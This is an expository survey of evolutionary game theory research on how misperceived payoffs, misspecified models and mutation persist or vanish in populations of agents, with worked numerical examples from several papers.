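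Agents can also learn wrong beliefs about how others play, and they may then coexist with accurate agents. In the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass. Passing raises their combined payoff, but a player who passes loses if the other stops on the next turn. Accurate players expect a stop on the last turn, so they would stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so they stop on the first and earn nothing. *Analogy-based* reasoners track only how often the other player stops overall. In a ten-turn game where the other player stops only on the last of its five turns, they expect a 20 per cent chance of a stop each time and keep passing.

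Suppose each pass adds 1 to the combined payoff, and a player who passes loses 2 if the other then stops. A rare analogy-based reasoner earns 3 on average against accurate players, who earn nothing against each other. But accurate players earn 5.5 against analogy-based reasoners, who earn 4.5 among themselves, so the population settles at 75 per cent analogy-based reasoners. In a more competitive version, where a player gets nothing whenever the other stops, accurate players always earn more than analogy-based reasoners.

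### When a few agents adopt a broader model

He and Libgober compare models in games. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study single-agent decisions, where an accurate model can't do worse than another but may never arise. Their mutants consider more possibilities than everyone else, but the truth may still not be among them.

Each generation fits its models to the results of the previous generation's actions. Children inherit their parents' model but not the parents' estimates, and models that lead to higher payoffs spread. The population starts in a Berk–Nash equilibrium where everyone shares one model, and then a few mutants adopt a broader one. The old behaviour *resists* if the population can return to it when mutants are very rare.

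A broader model changes nothing if it explains the results no better than the old one. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent's belief already fits its results exactly, so no broader model can disrupt the equilibrium, even one that contains the truth. The agent that puts in an effort of 8 is an example. If the fit is imperfect, a broader model can end the old behaviour in two ways.

In the direct route, mutants find a better action and multiply. Fudenberg and Lanzani give the example of sellers who can charge 2 or 10. Demand is 42 minus four times the price, so a price of 2 brings in 68 and a price of 10 only 20. But the sellers think the slope is at most 2.5 and the intercept at most 32. In equilibrium, a quarter of them charge 2, and they all believe the slope is 2.5 and the intercept 30. By these figures both prices bring in 50, so the sellers are indifferent between them, though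 they actually bring in 32 on average.

Suppose that a few mutant sellers allow for slopes up to 2.6. Their best-fitting estimate from the same sales is a slope of 2.6 and an intercept of 30.8. They expect a price of 2 to bring in 51.2 and a price of 10 only 48, so they charge 2. They actually earn 68, and they spread. This breaks the old equilibrium but does not establish correct beliefs. If all sellers allowed for slopes up to 2.6, only about 29 per cent would charge the better price in equilibrium.

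A broader model can also lower an agent's payoff. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe workers who think that a progressive tax takes the same share of every income. They choose an effort of 5 when 4 would be best. Some mutants realise that the rate may rise with income, but all their data come from incomes close to the point where the higher rate starts. They conclude that the rate rises steeply everywhere and reduce their effort to 3. The average payoffs are about 2.8 for an effort of 4, 2.6 for 5 and 2.5 for 3. The mutants have a better idea of the tax than their neighbours, but they earn less and die out.

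This overreaction is less likely if people's actions vary. Suppose buyers don't realise that sellers who ask for more have better goods. If they all make the same low offer, they never buy from the sellers with the best goods, so even a buyer who suspects the connection can't learn about those goods. If some buyers value the goods more and offer more, buyers can learn about the connection from those purchases. Fudenberg and Lanzani conclude that closed groups with similar tastes are more likely to keep their misperceptions.

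In the indirect route, the mutants may do badly, but everyone else learns from their results. Fudenberg and Lanzani's example is thalidomide, which doctors had used against insomnia. Doctors believed that nothing could treat morning sickness. They also knew that blocking blood vessel growth slows myeloma, a cancer, but not which drugs could do so without severe side effects. Some doctors noticed that patients with morning sickness had similar histamine levels to patients with insomnia, so they began to prescribe thalidomide in pregnancy. The drug did terrible harm to the fetuses, but the tragedy also revealed that it blocks blood vessel growth, which led to its successful use against myeloma.

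Doctors could accept this use while still believing that morning sickness was untreatable, so the indirect route changed what they did without requiring the new model to spread. This route works only if the old model already allows for a better action that nobody is taking, and the mutants' results provide the missing evidence for that action.

### How strongly learners respond to payoffs

Agents may also know which action pays more and still not take it reliably. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, let selection act on learners' sensitivity to payoff differences. Very sensitive learners almost always switch to the better action, while insensitive ones choose nearly at random. Sensitivity keeps increasing without limit in most versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma but settles at a finite level in many Snowdrift games. Couto and colleagues published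 the study in 2026 as *Evolution of noisy learning in games*.

The difference comes from how a partner responds to an agent's errors. In the Snowdrift game described earlier, each driver's better action is always the opposite of what the other is doing. Suppose the drivers reconsider their choices from time to time, one at a time. If both always switch to the better action, one ends up shovelling while the other waits, and they average a payoff of 3.

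Now suppose that one driver is less sensitive. When it reconsiders, it chooses to shovel 73 per cent of the time if the other is waiting and 12 per cent if the other is shovelling. It sometimes stops shovelling even though shovelling would give it a higher payoff. Its more sensitive partner may then start to shovel, and the less sensitive driver usually keeps waiting while it does. The less sensitive driver's payoff averages about 3.6, and its partner's 2.1. But a driver who chose at random would average only 2.6, so some sensitivity is still useful.

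In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a fully sensitive player defects whatever the other player does. Paired with such a player, an agent with the same limited sensitivity as this driver would cooperate 27 per cent of the time and average 0.73, when it could have had 1 by always defecting. Its errors don't change its partner's behaviour in a way that would make up for the loss.

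In some stag hunts, Couto and colleagues find that selection splits the population into types with different sensitivities.

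## Mutations that change behaviour but leave perception alone

Couto and colleagues' less sensitive drivers can tell which action pays more but don't always take it. An agent that misperceives its payoffs could also fail to act on what it perceives, and this might raise its objective payoff. The argument that misperception works as a commitment ignores this possibility. In Acemoglu and Yildiz's two-by-two game, the column player expects a row player who overvalues l to choose l, and so chooses R. Acemoglu and Yildiz object that natural selection gives no reason to assume that agents act on their perceptions.

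Many economists would call the assumption true by definition, because they infer preferences from choices. Acemoglu and Yildiz answer that this definition doesn't fit a model in which opponents see an agent's preferences before it chooses. Those preferences must exist before the choice, as visible anger does. A mutation could then change what an angry agent does without making it less angry.

### Four types instead of two

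In the game, r always earns the row player one unit more than l. The column player does best by playing L against r and R against l. Acemoglu and Yildiz let mutation change both the row player's perception and whether the row player acts on it, which gives four types. The column player can see the row player's perception but not whether the row player will act on it.

| Row player | Plays | Earns against L | Earns against R |
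|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, acts on its perception | r | 1 | 3 |
| Accurate, acts against its perception | l | 0 | 2 |
| Overvalues l, acts on its perception | l | 0 | 2 |
| Overvalues l, acts against its perception | r | 1 | 3 |

Suppose all row players overvalue l and therefore play it, so column players choose R and both sides earn 2. A mutant that also overvalues l but plays r looks the same as the other row players, so column players still choose R and the mutant earns 3.

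Such mutants spread in the same way that accurate mutants do when types are hidden. Column players eventually switch to L, and players on both sides end up earning 1.

Row players may still overvalue l at this point. Those who overvalue l but play r earn the same as accurate agents who play r, so selection favours neither type. The misperception can persist, but it no longer affects anyone's behaviour.

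Dekel and colleagues' theorem allows cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to last among agents who recognise each other's utilities. But the same kind of mutant could invade, because an agent with the residents' utility that defected anyway would earn 5 from each of them instead of 3. Stag hunters don't face this problem, because an agent whose partner hunts stag can't gain by hunting hare.

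### Misperceptions that behaviour undoes

For agents who decide alone, Acemoglu and Yildiz show that selection removes any perception that leads to worse choices, provided agents act on their perceptions. In Proposition 2, they drop this condition and show that a combination of perception and behaviour is neutrally stable exactly when it produces the fitness-maximising choice in every situation. The proof is the same as with the condition.

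Selection therefore acts only on the combination of how agents perceive their payoffs and how they act on those perceptions. Suppose taking a certain risk gives an agent more offspring. Some agents may find the risk fun and take it, while others find it too dangerous and take it anyway. Both kinds are *effectively rational*, and neither can displace the other. Acemoglu and Yildiz conclude that the biases people show in interviews and experiments need not affect the decisions that matter for fitness.

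Their main theorem, Proposition 5, extends this to games in which agents see each other's perceptions. The result depends on how much information those perceptions carry. In one of their examples, two agents each earn 1 by matching their action to the state of the world, which is A, B or C. Both recognise A and C, but the first agent mistakes B for A and the second mistakes B for C. If they both perceive A or both perceive C, they are right. If the first perceives A and the second perceives C, the state must be B. The agents can therefore always choose the right action, although neither ever perceives B.

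By the theorem, if a population is neutrally stable when perceptions and behaviour evolve together, its agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the average objective payoffs, given everything that their combined perceptions reveal.

1. Everyone in a match sees the same combination of perceptions, which therefore serves as a shared label for the situation.
2. Each label occurs in certain situations. The objective payoffs in these situations, averaged according to how often each one occurs, define a game for that label.
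3. Suppose that the residents' actions under some label are not a Nash equilibrium of this game. Some agent could then earn more by taking a different action whenever that label occurs.
4. A mutant with the residents' perceptions and this one change in behaviour earns more than they do. The others see the usual label and act as before, so the residents are not neutrally stable.

In this argument, the utilities that agents perceive serve only as labels. Agents can disagree about the payoffs and still behave as if they shared one unbiased view of them. The theorem describes what a stable population must look like but doesn't prove that every such equilibrium is stable.

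Acemoglu and Yildiz add that their analysis assumes no cognitive limits and applies only in the long run. If agents can't choose without error, perception may correct behaviour instead of the reverse. Mohlin and Rigos (2024), in *Preferences as Heuristics*, study an agent that makes mistakes, but fewer when more seems to be at stake. Selection acts on the agent's taste for one of two actions, such as telling the truth.

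For example, suppose that telling the truth is better by 2 in four cases out of five and worse by 2 in the fifth. Under the *logit* rule that Mohlin and Rigos use as an illustration, an agent with no taste for either action chooses correctly 88 per cent of the time in both kinds of case. A taste for truth worth 0.94 raises this to 95 per cent when truth is better and lowers it to 74 per cent when lying is better. The agent's average gain from telling the truth rises from 1.36 to 1.42, while an agent that never made mistakes would gain 1.6. Mohlin and Rigos prove that an agent that never makes mistakes needs no taste for either action. In their model, misperception makes up for unreliable behaviour, even if nobody else can see the misperception.

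### Shared blindness to a temptation

Proposition 5 allows one kind of misperception that does change behaviour. An agent that perceives two situations as identical can't act differently in them, unless another agent can tell them apart. If nobody can, agents may be able to trust each other where they otherwise couldn't. Acemoglu and Yildiz call this "suppression of information" and illustrate it with the following game.

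| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **l** | 3, 3 | −1, 1 |
| **r** | *w*, −5 | 0, 0 |

The number *w* is the row player's temptation to exploit a column player who chooses L. It is 0 half the time and 5 otherwise. If everyone sees *w*, the row player plays r when *w* is 5, so the column player plays R to protect itself and both get nothing. When *w* is 0, they can play l and L and earn 3 each, so each player averages at most 1.5.

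Now suppose everyone always perceives *w* as 2.5, its average. Playing l against L then seems better than playing r, so agents can choose l and L every time and earn 3. This is a misperception, because when *w* is 5 the row player could earn more from r. Suppose also that residents play r or R whenever they meet someone who perceives the game differently. A mutant in the row player's position could try to exploit them in three main ways.

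- It keeps the residents' perception but always plays r. It gets 5 half of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5.
- It recognises when *w* is 5. The column player notices this and chooses R, so the mutant gets nothing just when the temptation is high. It averages 1.5.
- It recognises when *w* is 0 and perceives 2.5 the rest of the time. It can then play r only when *w* is 5, and it gets 5. But when *w* is 0 the column player notices the difference and chooses R. The mutant again averages 2.5.

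No mutant can earn more than 3 as a column player either, so the blind population is neutrally stable. In the earlier game, a mutant could keep the visible misperception and act against it. Here, a mutant that keeps the misperception lacks the information it needs to choose the right moment.

The protection fails if the temptation is high too often. If *w* were 5 in 70% of cases, a mutant that always played r would average 3.5 and spread. Acemoglu and Yildiz also prove, under a mild condition, that ignorance can't reduce agents' average payoff in any situation below their minmax payoff there. If it did, a mutant that recognised the situation would do better, however the others responded.

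Shared blindness also requires that agents have no private knowledge. A mutant that secretly saw *w* could play l when *w* was 0 and r when *w* was 5. It would earn 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, an average of 4, and would spread. Acemoglu and Yildiz prove that when agents have such private perceptions, only Nash equilibria of the true game can be stable.

Later work develops the idea that people may gain by not distinguishing between situations. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) consider two equally common games. In both, mutual cooperation pays 9, mutual defection pays 1, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator pays 9.5 in the first game, a Prisoner's Dilemma, and 8.5 in the second, a stag hunt. Players who distinguish the games defect in the first and can cooperate only in the second, so they average at most 5. Players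 who treat the games as one, and are seen to do so, can cooperate in both and earn 9.

A player who treated the games as one but always defected would also average 9 against cooperators. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but with these exact numbers it isn't neutrally stable, because defectors would do better than cooperators against other defectors. If the stag hunt were slightly more common, always defecting would earn less than 9 against cooperators. Heller and Winter find that the advantage of treating the games as one also depends on opponents seeing how a player groups situations. One of their examples is a shop with a policy of refusing late returns whatever the circumstances.

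Players can also gain by treating different payoffs as equal within a single game. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022) compare games in which one player does this with games in which everyone does. When all players treat different payoffs as equal, they treat each other better than they would in a Nash equilibrium, at least in games where each player's action always affects the other in the same direction.

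### Whether feelings commit an agent to act

Heifetz and colleagues reply to Acemoglu and Yildiz that signs of a disposition are often hard to fake, as in Frank's example of the blush. This explains why opponents can trust the sign, but Acemoglu and Yildiz's mutant really does overvalue l, so it has nothing to fake. A blush may show that a person feels guilty about cheating, but that person could still cheat.

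The reply therefore also depends on the assumption that acting against a feeling carries a penalty. Heifetz and colleagues' model of costly signals can represent this penalty if we treat the displayed bonus as what an agent feels and the true bonus as what it acts on. The model's penalty for a gap between the two bonuses is then the penalty for overriding a feeling. With any such penalty, however small, some overconfidence survives in the effort game.

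Keeping out a mutant that overrides its perception takes a larger penalty in the two-by-two game than in the effort game. The mutant earns 3 instead of 2, so the penalty must be more than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, it would still earn 2.5 and spread. The games differ because an agent in the effort game can act on part of a bias, whereas a row player either plays l or doesn't.

### Agents who always take the same action

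DiGiovanni and colleagues consider mutants that don't respond to utilities. In the externality game, which includes the fishing example, they add fixed-action agents, which put in the same effort whomever they meet. The other types, here called reasoners, put some weight on the other player's payoff and choose the best effort given what they know about that player. Everyone knows everyone else's type, including the effort a fixed-action agent will choose. Unlike Acemoglu and Yildiz's mutants, fixed-action agents don't mislead anyone.

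DiGiovanni and colleagues introduce these mutations because reasoners can be exploited. Spite is profitable because an accurate fisher cuts back when a spiteful one works harder. A fixed-action fisher who always puts in 4 doesn't cut back. Against this fisher, a spiteful reasoner with a weight of −0.2 puts in 4.2 and earns 15.96, less than the 16 that fixed-action fishers earn against each other. An accurate reasoner also puts in 4 against a fixed-action fisher and earns 16, so the two types tie.

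Spiteful reasoners are also neutrally stable. They put in 4.17 and earn 15.63 each, and no fixed effort earns more against them, but a fisher who always puts in 4.17 earns the same. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that such ties are unavoidable in a class of symmetric games. No type is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, whether the population consists of fixed-action agents who play the accurate equilibrium or of reasoners whose weight on the other's payoff is stable against other weights.

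The ties let the population drift. If fishers who always put in 4.17 became common by chance, spite would lose its advantage, since these fishers never cut back. Once they had replaced about half of a population of spiteful reasoners, an accurate reasoner would earn more than the residents.

If reasoning lowers fitness even slightly, a fisher who always puts in an effort of 4.17 does strictly better than the spiteful reasoners it imitates, so it can spread among them without drift. But a population of such fishers is also unstable, since a lower effort earns more against 4.17. Only an effort of 4 is the best reply to itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that whenever reasoning lowers fitness, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to always play the accurate equilibrium. Agents who follow this strategy behave accurately but have no utility guiding them.

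### One utility for several games

This result applies to agents who play a single game. An agent with fixed efforts that plays many games needs a separate effort for each, unless it uses the same effort in games that call for different ones. A reasoner can apply one weight to all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalise agents for each distinct rule they use, whether the rule is a fixed effort or a weight.

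DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated 10 agents over 30 rounds. The agents played two externality games with *m* = 1 and different values of κ, which determines how much one agent's effort helps or harms the other. In each round, an agent usually switched to the strategy that would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population. The probability that it switched to a random strategy instead began at 1 per cent, declined each round and was zero from round 22. The researchers note that this process is more like learning over a lifetime than genetic inheritance.

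Reasoning lowered an agent's payoff by 0.00001. In the main experiments, each rule lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002. These values were chosen to be about the smallest at which reasoners almost always took over.

- When effort had almost no effect on the other agent in one game, the other game determined the evolved weight. Agents became altruistic if effort was clearly helpful there and spiteful if it was clearly harmful. If κ was between −0.1 and 0.1, the weight stayed close to zero.
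- When κ was 0.5 in half of the encounters and −0.5 in the other half, agents became altruistic.
- When a strongly harmful game (κ = −0.75) accompanied a weakly helpful one (κ = 0.05), agents became spiteful even if the harmful game made up only about a tenth of encounters. A strongly helpful game had the opposite effect.
- When one of the games almost never occurred, agents used one fixed effort for both.

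Under the payoff formula, an even mix of the helpful and harmful games produces altruism because agents put in more effort in the helpful game, so more is at stake there. On its own, the helpful game would lead to a weight of 0.33 and the harmful one to −0.2. The even mix leads to about 0.15.

The formula also shows how much the outcome depends on the payoff an agent loses by using a rule. The next table gives the average payoff of three types in a population of reasoners with this weight, when reasoning lowers the payoff by 0.00001.

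| Type | Before costs | Each rule lowers payoff by 0.001 | Each rule lowers payoff by 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic reasoner | 0.3090 | 0.3080 | 0.3075 |
| Best fixed effort for each game | 0.3104 | 0.3084 | 0.3074 |
| Same fixed effort in both games | 0.2921 | 0.2911 | 0.2906 |

A fixed-action agent gains an extra 0.0014 by adapting its effort to each game, but it then needs one more rule than the altruist. Altruists can therefore resist it only if the penalty per rule is greater than 0.0014. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.0015 was enough for reasoners to take over in every mix of these two games that DiGiovanni and colleagues tried. With no penalty, most populations played the accurate equilibrium. At intermediate penalties, they switched back and forth between accurate reasoners and agents with fixed efforts.

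DiGiovanni and colleagues admit that the payoff penalty for a rule may look unrealistically large compared with the penalty for reasoning. They reply that an agent develops its ability to reason once, but has to learn a new rule for each situation and recognise when to use it. The difference between the two penalties is also what protects the altruists, so the ratio matters less than it seems to. If reasoning lowered payoffs by 0.01, a thousand times as much as in the simulations, altruists could still resist both fixed-action types as long as each rule lowered payoffs by 0.0115.

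More games would help reasoners too. With ten equally common games, a fixed-action agent that adapted to each would need nine more rules than a reasoner. If adapting still earned it only 0.0014 more on average, a penalty of about 0.00016 per rule would cancel the gain. But a single weight may fit ten varied games less well than it fits two, which would increase the gain from adapting. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated only pairs of games of the same form, and they leave to other research how much energy different kinds of thinking actually use.

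Their argument therefore gives a reason for agents to apply the same utilities across many situations, and for these utilities to include concern for others. It doesn't answer Acemoglu and Yildiz's objection, because it assumes that reasoners act on the utilities that others see.

### Which mutations are plausible

Acemoglu and Yildiz's proof allows a mutation to change only what an agent does under one label. A less precise mutation would do much more damage. Suppose the two-by-two game makes up a tenth of an agent's decisions, and the agent perceives its payoffs correctly in the rest. If a mutation made the agent act against its perceptions everywhere, the agent would gain 1 in each decision in the game. If it lost 1 in every other decision, it would be worse off by 0.8 on average. DiGiovanni and colleagues' penalty per rule counts against precise mutations, since an exception for one situation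 is an additional rule.

But people do seem able to make some exceptions. Someone can be furious and still decide not to take revenge. A general capacity for self-control could counteract many misperceptions without a separate mutation for each, as long as people used it mainly when acting on a feeling would be harmful. The objection is therefore strongest for feelings that people can easily override.

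The argument that mutations could change behaviour without changing perception is weaker where people learn their behaviour from how outcomes feel. An agent born with a tendency to play r would gradually switch to l if l felt more rewarding. Torsell models this kind of learning in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, using a bargaining game. Two players each demand a low, medium or high share of a resource and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total. Selfish players value only their own share, while fair-minded ones also dislike any difference between the shares. Partners play repeatedly and adjust their demands to what the other has done so far. Fair-minded players earn more on average, and they take over from any starting fraction of the population above zero under any payoff-monotonic dynamics, in which higher-earning types spread faster.

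An agent that disliked inequality but made the same demands as a selfish player would earn what selfish players earn, because its partners respond to its demands. The overconfident agents described earlier are in a similar position if their opponents adjust to the effort they see. A mutant that was overconfident but worked only as hard as an accurate agent would lose the benefit of its opponents' reduced effort. Acemoglu and Yildiz's objection therefore applies mainly to encounters in which opponents must respond to a feeling before seeing any action.

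In such encounters, a misperception can still work as a commitment if opponents can read the agent's intentions as well as its feelings. Suppose column players choose R when they think a row player intends to play l, and L when they think it intends to play r. If they are right with probability *a* in both cases, a misperceiver who plays l earns 2*a* on average, and one who plays r earns 3 − 2*a*. Playing l is better only if *a* is above three quarters. Heller and Winter cite a 2014 experiment which suggests that people who watch 30 seconds of conversation between players can predict their choices better than chance, but in this game they would have to be right more than three quarters of the time.

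## How recurrent mutation keeps misperceptions in a population

Whether a misperception lasts depends on which mutations can arise and how often they do. Suppose a simulation ends with a tenth of its agents misperceiving their payoffs. Three different processes could produce that share. Selection may favour the misperception, as it favours visible overconfidence among fishers. The misperception may instead make no difference to anyone's choices, so that its share changes only by chance, which is called *neutral drift*. Or it may leave its carriers with fewer offspring while mutation keeps producing new carriers.

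### The balance between mutation and selection

The replicator dynamics described earlier leave out mutation, and the *replicator-mutator equation* adds it. Let type *j* have share *x*ⱼ and fitness *f*ⱼ, and let *m*ⱼᵢ be the probability that a child of type *j* is of type *i*. The share of type *i* in the next generation is then

*x*ᵢ′ = Σⱼ *x*ⱼ · *f*ⱼ · *m*ⱼᵢ / *f̄*,

where *f̄* is the population's average fitness. Each type therefore consists of its own unmutated children and the mutant children of other types.

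Suppose there are only two types. Accurate agents have a fitness of 1, and misperceivers have a fitness of 1 − *s*. A share *u* of accurate agents' children mutate into misperceivers, and all children of misperceivers misperceive.

1. If misperceivers have share *x*, average fitness is 1 − *sx*.
2. Accurate agents come only from accurate parents, so their share in the next generation is (1 − *x*)(1 − *u*)/(1 − *sx*).
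3. In a steady state this equals their present share, 1 − *x*. Therefore 1 − *u* = 1 − *sx*, which gives *x* = *u*/*s*.

With a mutation rate of 0.001, misperceivers make up 10 per cent of the population if their fitness loss is 0.01 and 0.25 per cent if it is 0.4.

Small misperceptions can thus be common without being an advantage. In the effort game, for example, overconfidence has no benefit if opponents can't see it. Accurate agents earn 0.16, and an agent with a hidden bonus of 0.053 earns 0.0007 less, or about 0.44 per cent. If one in a thousand children of accurate parents had this bonus, about 23 per cent of the population would be overconfident.

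The formula applies only when the loss, *s*, is greater than the mutation rate, *u*. If the loss is smaller, accurate agents disappear even though they have more offspring, because too many of their children misperceive. The exception is when some misperceivers' children mutate back, which keeps accurate agents in the population at a low share.

At the balance between mutation and selection, average fitness is 1 − *s* · (*u*/*s*), or 1 − *u*. The loss in average fitness therefore doesn't depend on how harmful the misperception is, because a more harmful one is proportionally rarer.

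### Perceptions that drift

Harmless and harmful misperceptions coexist in Salahshour's public goods game, where agents contribute if their perceived benefit exceeds their perceived cost. Agents inherit both perceived values, which lie between 0 and 1. They play in groups of five, where all contributions are multiplied by *r*, so the true cost of contributing one unit is 1 and the true benefit to the contributor is *r*/5. Agents also get a payoff of 1 from other activities, and they reproduce in proportion to their total true payoff. Each trait has a 0.001 probability of mutating in a child, which then gets a new value drawn uniformly from the whole range. The simulations start with 10,000 agents who perceive no benefit and have random perceived costs.

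When agents meet at random, cooperation doesn't evolve if *r* is below 5, that is, if a contributor gets back less than it puts in. Agents who inherit an instruction to contribute or not behave in much the same way. Selection acts only on whether agents contribute, so all agents who keep their unit have the same number of offspring on average, however wrong their figures are.

Mutation gives roughly 6 in 10,000 children of non-contributors perceptions that make them contribute, so a few contributors remain. By the formula above, if *r* is 3, each contributor loses 0.4 out of a payoff of about 1, and contributors make up about 0.15 per cent of the population. If *r* is 4.9, each loses only 0.02, and they make up about 3 per cent.

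Perceptions vary much more than behaviour. Salahshour finds that the ratio of perceived benefit to perceived cost follows a *power law*, in which the frequency of a large value *z* is proportional to 1/*z*ᵏ, with *k* close to 2. He concludes that selection acts strongly on behaviour but hardly at all on the diversity of perceptions.

The way mutation draws new values is enough to explain this exponent. If perceptions are spread evenly over all combinations in which the cost exceeds the benefit, one agent in ten perceives a cost at least ten times the benefit, and one in a hundred perceives a cost at least a hundred times the benefit. These shares imply an exponent of 2.

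Salahshour's other exponents fit the same explanation. If perceptions are spread evenly but selection removes nearly everyone who would contribute, very low perceived costs are rare, because the remaining agents must perceive a benefit that is lower still. The inverse of the perceived cost should then have an exponent of 3, and he measures 3.02 when *r* is 2. When *r* is 5, contributing no longer lowers an agent's payoff, so selection removes nobody and the exponent should be 2, and he measures 1.93.

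The lifespans of individual perceptions also seem to result from chance. If carriers of a perception have one child each on average, the probability that the perception survives for *t* generations falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so lifespans follow a power law with an exponent of 2. Salahshour measures exponents between 1.93 and 1.95 for four values of *r*. He attributes such patterns to random growth and decline among diverse lineages.

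Salahshour also tried mutations that shift a trait only slightly from the parent's value, and reports that this doesn't affect the results. One would expect this of neutral traits, since small steps in both directions also spread them evenly over their range in the long run.

### When perceptions influence the rest of the group

In a second version of the game, agents also take account of what others think. Let *A* be an agent's own perceived benefit minus its perceived cost, and let *B* be the average of this difference among the others in its group. The agent inherits a weight *q* between 0 and 1 and contributes if

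(1 − *q*)·*A* + *q*·*B* > 0.

An agent with *A* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, for example, contributes unless the rest of its group has an average below −0.2. An agent's perceptions now affect its payoff even when they don't change its own choice, because they can lead others to contribute. The model assumes that group members know each other's perceptions, so it belongs with the models of visible types.

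Cooperation evolves in this version even when agents meet at random, though for many values of *r* only some agents contribute. Agents who see a net benefit in contributing tend to give more weight to the group's view, while those who see a net cost tend to ignore it.

To find out why agents remain so diverse, Salahshour limited each of the three traits to 0 or 1, which gives eight types. Agents with *q* = 1 now follow the average of the whole group, including themselves. He shows that no type is evolutionarily stable when *r* is between 1 and the size of the group. Three of the types show why, with *r* = 3 and groups of five. All payoffs are in addition to the base payoff of 1.

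1. In a population of *defectors*, who perceive only a cost and ignore the group, everyone gets 0. A *neutral follower* perceives neither cost nor benefit and goes along with the group. It also defects among defectors, so it ties with them. But a group made up entirely of neutral followers is indifferent. Salahshour averages over all equilibria in such cases, so they contribute half the time and get 1 each.
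2. An *optimistic follower* perceives only a benefit. One of them is enough to tip a group of neutral followers towards contributing, so it gets 2 instead of 1.
3. A defector among four optimistic followers doesn't change the group's mind. The four contribute, and the defector gets 2.4.

The first step is difficult in large groups. If neutral followers make up 1 per cent of the population, the chance that a follower in a group of five has only followers as groupmates is one in 100 million. In a group of three, the chance is one in 10,000. Salahshour finds that cooperation can evolve in groups of three when *r* is only slightly above 1. For some higher values of *r*, such as 2.3, the types in these groups replace each other in a repeating cycle. In groups of four or five, they settle into a stable mixture.

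These shifts between types can also reduce cooperation when contributing becomes more productive. In groups of three, raising *r* to about 1.5 first helps optimistic followers, but defectors who exploit them then become more common, and overall cooperation declines.

Some perceptions still drift in this version. When Salahshour solved the replicator-mutator equation from different starting points, he got the same level of cooperation but sometimes different mixtures of perceptions.

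### Cycles, population size and rare mutation

In the cycle of defectors, conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators described earlier, each type grows when another is common. But a type that becomes very rare can die out by chance. If conditional cooperators die out while unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can take over for good. Mutation prevents this by bringing back missing types.

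Salahshour and Couzin use 10,000 agents and a mutation rate of 0.001, so about ten newborns in each generation get a new level of altruism. When mutual cooperation pays 4.5, on average one of the ten is a defector, one is a conditional cooperator and eight are unconditional cooperators, so mutation soon reintroduces any type that dies out. With 100 agents and the same rate, mutation would produce a new conditional cooperator only about once in 100 generations.

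The supplementary tests confirm that population size and mutation rate matter. In smaller populations or with rarer mutation, random drift can lead one type to take over completely. The population may then alternate between long periods of high and low altruism. A single simulation run could therefore end with everyone altruistic or everyone selfish, depending on when it stopped.

Population size also determines how many harmless misperceptions exist at once. Two agents have the same neutral perception if they inherited it unchanged from a common ancestor. In a population of *N* agents with mutation rate *u*, the probability that two agents match in this way is about 1/(1 + 2*Nu*). At a mutation rate of 0.001, it is about 5 per cent for 10,000 agents and 83 per cent for 100. A large population therefore holds many neutral perceptions at once, and a small one usually has a single common perception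 that occasionally changes.

To save computing time, some researchers assume that mutation is extremely rare. As *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) explains, the population then consists of a single type most of the time, and each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. A formula gives the mutant's chance of taking over, which makes such simulations many orders of magnitude faster. But the assumption excludes stable mixtures of types. It also excludes misperceptions that persist only because mutation keeps producing them, since *u*/*s* shrinks to zero along with *u*.

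Rare mutation can still have a large effect on behaviour if each mutant changes the whole population. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies what happens after Robson's secret handshake has succeeded. The agents in its model inherit strategies instead of utilities, but an agent that valued cooperating only with those who gave its signal would behave the same way. Giving the signal lowers an agent's payoff. As in Robson's model, imitators who give the signal but always defect eventually replace the cooperators. Mutants with a new signal, which the imitators don't give, can then start the process again.

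Wiseman and Yilankaya prove that as the mutation rate approaches zero, agents cooperate half the time on average. This fraction need not depend on the mutation rate because cooperative and uncooperative periods both end when a suitable mutant arrives. If mutation becomes half as frequent, both kinds of period last about twice as long, and their shares of the total time stay the same. The published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), states the more general result that agents cooperate for a positive fraction of the time.

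In simulations with more frequent mutation, Wiseman and Yilankaya find that cooperation can last for long periods. It generally does better when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator brings little extra. In some cases, however, a higher payoff for exploiting cooperators increases cooperation.

No single handshake is stable here, but cooperation keeps returning. It can return only if mutation produces signals that imitators don't already give. If mutation could produce only one signal, imitators could give it too, and cooperation would not return.

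### A trait that rises without selection

Mutation can also create the appearance of selection. Suppose a trait can take any value between 0 and 1, everyone starts at 0, and each newborn has a probability *ν* of getting a new value drawn evenly from the whole range. If the trait has no effect on anything, its expected average after *t* generations is

½ · (1 − (1 − *ν*)ᵗ).

At a mutation rate of 0.001, the trait's average value is about 0.05 after 100 generations, 0.32 after 1,000 and 0.50 after 5,000. If the trait is called altruism, a graph of these averages looks like the evolution of altruism.

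Salahshour and Couzin's altruism trait has this range, starting point and kind of mutation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3, all agents with a trait below 0.2 defect against everyone. Selection doesn't favour any of these agents over the others, so their average altruism drifts towards 0.1 even though none of them cooperates.

The mutations also favour cooperation. When the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4.5, every agent with a trait above 0.2 cooperates unconditionally, and 80 per cent of new trait values are above 0.2. A high level of cooperation in this game would not by itself show that selection favours it. But when the payoff is 3, 60 per cent of new values still produce unconditional cooperators, and cooperation doesn't evolve. The difference in cooperation between the two games is far too large for mutation to explain.

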